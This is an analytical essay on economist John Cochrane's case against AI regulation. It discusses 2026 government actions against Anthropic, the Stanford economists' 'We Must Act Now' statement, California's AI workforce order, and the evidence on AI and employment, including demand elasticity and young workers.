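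The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). But in August a California court had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

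The secret standard, the letter aimed at one company, and the retaliation found by a court are all things Cochrane fears from official discretion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order arbitrary and says it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. If a model loses half its value every six months, as Cochrane supposes, 19 days off the market cost about 7 percent of that value. His censorship argument also has some support, because CISA, one of the agencies under the *Murthy* settlement, helps design the framework. But the test named in the order covers hacking, and there is no public evidence that officials have demanded particular answers from a model.

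Capture by incumbents explains these events poorly. Anthropic is one of the largest AI companies and had asked for regulation, yet the government treated it most harshly and then held back OpenAI. Transformer reports that the complaint apparently came from Amazon, which sells its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic. The broader public-choice explanation that officials were pursuing their own security and political aims fits better.

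The June order also creates a problem for Cochrane, because Congress had passed no AI licensing law. Just Security had argued that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Yet Commerce achieved much the same effect as a permit system for 18 days by stretching an old law. Leaving AI unregulated therefore did not prevent officials from using their discretion. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. A law with published thresholds, deadlines and appeals could leave officials less discretion than they exercised in June. Cochrane could reply that judges should first enforce the limits in existing law, and that lobbyists would help write the thresholds.

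### Does a bad record condemn every rule?

An earlier version of this dispute took place in April 2024, when the economics blogger Tabarrok (2024) argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who fear AI should not want governments to control it. He argued that politicians gain little from preventing disasters that would fall mostly on foreigners and future generations, and a lot from building weapons. As an example, he wrote that governments held back civilian nuclear power while racing to build bombs. He also warned that good intentions do not last, citing American environmental law of the 1970s, which now obstructs solar and wind farms while oil and gas have exemptions.

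Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know all this and still think an unregulated race would be worse. He compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, distrusted that reasoning because a desperate remedy could cause a disaster, such as a totalitarian government. When another commenter asked why anyone would trust companies that care only about the next quarter, Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer looks after his soil because it affects the price of the farm. This is a good argument that owners consider the long term, but it doesn't address externalities, since the farm's price does not fall when its pesticide poisons a river downstream.

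Kokotajlo thought the testing regimes then under discussion were at high risk of capture, and he did not want more regulation in general. His minimal proposal was that companies should publish what their most capable internal systems can do and explain why they expect those systems to behave as intended. A narrow proposal like this is the best reply to Cochrane's history, because a poor average record is a reason to examine each proposal carefully but does not show that a narrow one will fail. Governments removed lead from petrol despite the industry's opposition, for example, and few people would undo that.

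Rules also differ in how much discretion they give officials. Under preapproval, an official can stop a product by rejecting it or by not responding. An incident-reporting rule only requires the company to describe what happened, and under liability law a judge decides after hearing both sides. Neither lets anyone approve a model's opinions beforehand. Reporting rules can still do harm, because paperwork burdens small firms most and officials can use disclosure to pressure companies over speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

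### What Cochrane offers instead

In the conclusion that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, Cochrane proposes competition, the rule of law and stronger civil institutions as his alternative. He wants "a government of rights, not of permissions", and trusts civil society, "not just federal regulatory agencies", to find problems and fix them as they occur. By writing "just", he leaves agencies some role, but he does not say which.

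Competition should work fairly well against faults that customers notice. Cochrane complains that chatbots already give "the party line on vaccines", and a user who agrees with him can try another company's model. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* objects that the market will not correct private censorship on its own, and that waiting to regulate social media let a few firms entrench themselves. But users can leave a chatbot more easily than a social network that all their friends use. Competition does much less to protect people outside the transaction, such as fraud victims, because fraudsters will pay for the model that helps them most.

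The events of 2026 partly tested the other institutions. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the June order, reporters described how the order came about, and several senators wrote to the administration asking about the framework. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The export controls ended within three weeks, though the new safeguards may have contributed more to that than any lawsuit did.

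## Jobs and the 2026 call to steer AI

In July 2026 Cochrane argued mostly with other economists. On July 13, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released "We Must Act Now", a statement of fewer than 100 words. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They think this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and far higher living standards among the possible benefits. They therefore call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" for steering AI. *Steering* means using policy to push AI development toward some uses, such as assisting workers, and away from others, such as replacing them.

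Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, organised the call with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios (2026) reported two days later that the number was approaching 2,000. The signatories included Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, who are on the left, and Tyler Cowen, an economist with libertarian leanings. According to FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), a commentary from a free-market foundation, Alex Tabarrok also signed, despite his 2024 essay against AI regulation.

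The text could attract such a range of signatories because it names no policy. Daron Acemoglu, Cochrane's opponent in "Just Relax", refused to sign the first version and helped to revise it. He says the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people do) is in effect an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. He, David Autor and Simon Johnson have proposed using public spending, grants and antitrust law to raise workers' share of the returns, according to City Journal's *"Pro-Worker AI" Means Deregulation*. The other signatories did not endorse that programme. Two days after the release, Cowen was still asking Acemoglu what "pro-worker AI" meant, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026).

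### Can anyone steer AI?

Cochrane wrote "You must be kidding" on X, then expanded on this in his post "AI regulation" and on the Cato Institute podcast. He said he was embarrassed that fellow economists had skipped their own test for regulation and named no market failure.

Losing a job to a machine is not usually a market failure. A clerk replaced by a program is like a restaurant owner who loses diners to a cheaper rival. The loss is real, but it comes through prices, and customers gain from the same change. The signatories could have named better examples of market failure. Hardly anyone can buy private insurance against their occupation disappearing, because the people most at risk would be the keenest to buy it. Taxes may also favour machines over workers. In 2020 Acemoglu and two co-authors estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 percent or more and equipment and software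 at 10 percent or less, so a firm might install a machine that does the job no better than a worker. Fixing either problem doesn't require predicting the future of AI, and Cochrane might even welcome a lower tax on wages.

He also said that economists were already writing many papers on AI, and that writing such papers was the one activity in which AI had clearly raised productivity. He doubted that more papers would help, since economists are bad at predicting the effects of wholly new technologies.

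His main objection was to steering by people who admit they do not know where the technology is going. He asked who would decide what "benefits society". In his experience, governments steer by slowing things down to protect somebody, first taxis from Uber and then Uber's drivers from driverless cars. When the podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, suggested the advance orders for Covid vaccines as a counterexample, Cochrane agreed that it "was a great one". The example shows what kind of steering can work. Officials who place an advance order describe the result they want and pay if somebody delivers it. They could do the same for an AI tutor that raises pupils' reading scores, but not easily for AI that "complements workers", because nobody can tell at the time of purchase whether a program will do so.

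Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, refused to sign for much the same reason. He thinks a panel trying to pick the kinds of AI that create jobs would hand out rewards and punishments almost at random. James Watt could not have known in 1765 whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them at higher pay. Smith disagrees with Cochrane about security, where he thinks the threat from AI is very severe and governments must act.

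Smith also feared that the organisers would publish their actual proposals later and that readers would connect him with them. Brad DeLong, a former Clinton administration official who is well to Cochrane's left, called this "a very fair point" when he reposted the piece as *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*. In *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, Kling (2026) told readers to respect every signatory slightly less. He could not see how Acemoglu, known for predicting small economic effects from AI, could sign a text about a second and larger Industrial Revolution. Karpf, in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, treats the letter as part of the AI industry's publicity.

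Andrew McAfee has written about technology and work with Brynjolfsson for 15 years. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* he edited his friend's statement instead of signing it. He kept the urgent call for research but replaced the call to steer AI with a call for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly". This is close to Cochrane's view that governments can react "in real time if and when" problems occur, though McAfee wants to prepare in advance. Korinek's answer to both is that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years, which is less time than Congress can take to pass a law.

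### What California ordered

Since the statement contained no policies, Cochrane looked for them in California. On 21 May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on AI and work, which he presented as the first of its kind in the country. Cochrane read it as a preview of what centrist Democrats would do in Washington. He described its worker-owned collectives, subsidised employment and help for depressed areas as "straight from the 1930s". He said that Fresno had an unemployment problem long before AI and that people had been proposing worker ownership for 70 years.

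All three ideas appear among the 14 directives in the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), but mostly as things to study. State agencies must review subsidised employment schemes, severance pay and payment in shares. They must also look for regulatory barriers to employee-owned companies, which is a kind of deregulation. Another directive asks for options to make AI serve the public good, possibly including a mandatory programme to redirect some of AI companies' revenue. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the order does not have the force of law and does not regulate AI systems directly. The ICLE's *The AI Jobs Panic Comes to Sacramento*, from a law and economics centre that shares Cochrane's doubts, mocks the governor for wanting to "convene 14 task forces".

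Newsom also ordered a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment. Cochrane has reason to like this part, because anyone who plans to wait and react in real time needs something like it.

His best criticism is that mandatory severance discourages hiring. Suppose a state requires employers to pay $20,000 to each worker they replace with AI, and an employer sees a one in four chance of replacing a new hire this way. The rule adds $5,000 to the expected cost of hiring anyone, so some people will not be hired. Cochrane says that firing someone in Europe costs $100,000. That is far too high as a general figure, but economists have found that strict job protection does reduce hiring as well as firing, and that young people tend to lose most from it. The effect on total unemployment is less clear. Denmark makes dismissal fairly easy and spends heavily on benefits and retraining, so a government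 can protect workers without making them hard to fire.

California has since enacted modest measures. On 30 September Newsom signed a law requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automation has caused a mass layoff. The law leaves the existing 60 days' notice and the penalties unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) by Littler, an employment law firm. Newsom also approved some limits on employers' use of AI to dismiss or monitor workers, though Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that the unions had wanted more.

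### Why machines have not ended work

Cochrane thinks the fear of mass unemployment rests on the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so every automated job is lost for good. Carters, farmhands and monks who copied books all lost work to machines, and they or the next generation found other work.

He describes several ways this happens. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so if software answers a worker's email, the worker has more time for the other tasks. Hinton was wrong about radiologists partly because reading scans is only some of what they do. If software handles personnel, legal and compliance work, a few people can also start a company that once needed a large office. When workers produce more, their product gets cheaper and customers buy more of it.

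This last effect can raise or lower employment, depending on how customers respond. Suppose 100 weavers each make 10 rolls of cloth a week, and a new loom lets each of them make 20. If competition halves the price, the number of weavers needed depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price:

| Elasticity of demand | Rolls sold per week | Weavers needed |
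|---|---|---|
| Before the new loom | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 |

If productivity is multiplied by A and the elasticity of demand is ε, employment is multiplied by A^(ε − 1), because sales grow by a factor of A^ε while each worker makes A times as much. When productivity doubles, employment rises by about 41 percent if ε is 1.5 and falls by about 29 percent if it is 0.5. The formula assumes that wages stay steady and the price falls fully in line with productivity. A monopolist would keep some of the saving, so sales and employment would grow less.

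Cochrane's example is British textiles in the early 1800s, where output soared and employment rose. This fits an elasticity above 1, which makes sense when most people own few clothes. The economist James Bessen found the same pattern in the United States, where machines cut the labour needed for a yard of cloth by about 98 percent during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew. Later, once people had most of the cloth they wanted, demand stopped keeping up with productivity and the jobs disappeared.

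Demand for food was inelastic from the start. People do not eat twice as much when food prices halve, so tractors drove workers off the land. Those workers found jobs because other industries were growing. If cheaper code leads companies to order far more software, programming jobs may grow as jobs in the early cotton mills did. If not, programmers will need to find other work.

Cochrane admits that the skilled weavers lost wages. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and hardly any by 1860, and their pay had more than halved even before the power loom spread widely. Workers in general also waited a long time to share in the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Cochrane's promise that "our children and grandchildren" will be better off is consistent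 with this, but middle-aged workers may retire before they see the benefits.

### Turnover, and the figures behind it

Cochrane gave three figures from memory on the podcast, and all of them need correcting.

- He said that 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900. Agriculture employed about 41 percent of the workforce then, and 70 percent is closer to the share in the 1820s.
- He said that about 2.5 million people lose their jobs each month and 2.6 million find new ones. In 2025 official surveys showed about 5 million people leaving jobs each month and about as many starting them. Most of the leavers quit, and employers laid off or fired about 1.7 million.
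- He called a 4.1 percent unemployment rate something unseen since the 1960s. The rate was lower than that in parts of 2000, throughout 2019 and again in 2023, when it touched 3.4 percent. It had also risen to about 4.5 percent in late 2025, so it had not held steady for two years as he thought.

The corrections barely weaken Cochrane's argument about turnover. Acemoglu told Bloomberg in 2024 that AI would take over, or at least heavily assist with, only about 5 percent of jobs within a decade. Even if all of those jobs disappeared, the United States would lose about 8 million. Spread evenly over the decade, that would be about 67,000 a month and would add about 4 percent to ordinary layoffs.

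It probably would not happen evenly. Chinese imports eliminated roughly 2 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, a tiny number compared with normal turnover, but Autor and his colleagues found that employment in the worst-hit areas was still depressed a decade later. A laid-off worker usually looks for the same kind of job at another firm, which doesn't help if every firm is cutting those jobs.

Other economists are less sure than Cochrane that AI will add jobs overall. In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth.

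### The evidence on young workers

Bourne asked Cochrane about the finding that worries many of the signatories. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment by age. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones. A November 2025 revision put the relative decline at 16 percent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and were absent where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

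Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms ended a hiring spree at about the same time. The researchers compared workers within the same firm and month, which removes shocks that affect a firm's whole staff equally. They also got similar results when they excluded technology firms. But a firm that stops expanding often stops hiring beginners first, and the comparison cannot fully remove that effect.

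Cochrane called the evidence anecdotal, said that graduate hiring rises and falls, and suggested that a degree in communications or gender studies may be poor preparation for any workplace. But the payroll data are too extensive to be called anecdotal, and the choice of degree doesn't explain the result, because young software developers were among the worst hit. FEE argues that British taxes, benefits and minimum wages have made young people expensive to hire. That may be right about Britain, but it doesn't explain a gap between occupations inside American firms.

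The national figures support his argument better. Smith found that the employment rates of Americans aged 20 to 24, and of young graduates, were about the same in July 2026 as before ChatGPT. McAfee adds that software job postings were rising and that firms using AI were adding workers faster than others. But fast-growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, and they may be taking business from rivals that are shrinking.

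Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues built California's dashboard, the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), with the state's employment department to count claims for unemployment insurance. The first results showed no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations, according to the California Governor's Office's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026). Claims did increase among exposed workers with degrees and, more persistently, among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the dashboard is weakest for the group in which the payroll researchers found the damage, because people need a record of earnings to claim and a graduate who never finds a first job does not show up.

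The evidence so far fits a slowdown in hiring beginners for some occupations, with AI as one likely cause, and no general loss of jobs. The signatories wrote about AI that may exist within ten years, and the employment figures for 2026 are little help in predicting its effects. The evidence does rule out mass unemployment today, but the signatories did not claim it had arrived.

### If AI can do every task

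Cochrane says anyone who wants to worry should worry about wages, not jobs. India has more jobs than the United States because it has more people, but the important difference between the two countries is in wages. He expects some wages to fall, but he expects people who know how to use AI to earn more.

Some economists fear something much worse. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI able to do all human work could drive wages below what a person needs to live on. He rejects the step in Cochrane's mechanism from more output to more work for humans. This does not commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, because he can still accept that there is no limit to the work people want done. When cloth got cheaper, mills needed more weavers because every loom still needed someone to tend it. If AI can do every task, a firm with more customers can rent more computers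 instead, and so can new firms in new industries. No task in the bundle is left for the worker to move to, and no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs for the same work.

The usual reply is that comparative advantage lets people earn a living even when a machine is better at everything, as long as the machine has something more valuable to do. Suppose an hour of computer time can produce either $100 worth of research or ten letters. A letter written by the computer then costs $10 in lost research, so a person who writes one letter an hour can earn up to $10 an hour. But if companies build so many computers that another hour of computer time is worth only $1, the letter costs 10 cents and the person earns at most 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to do, but it may not pay enough to live on.

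Cochrane could answer that this kind of AI may never arrive, that people will keep paying for human nurses, teachers and musicians, and that goods would become very cheap. Cheap goods would help, but land and energy would stay scarce, and the owners of computers could outbid workers for them. His historical cases are a poor guide here because workers displaced by looms and tractors moved into jobs those machines couldn't do.

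Making workers easier to hire would not solve this problem either, though it might solve ordinary job losses. People would need income from something other than work. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) mentions "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in productive assets, though the phrase does not appear in the order itself. A broad fund of shares would work better than the worker-owned firms Cochrane laughed at, because employees who own part of their company can lose both their wages and their savings if it fails.
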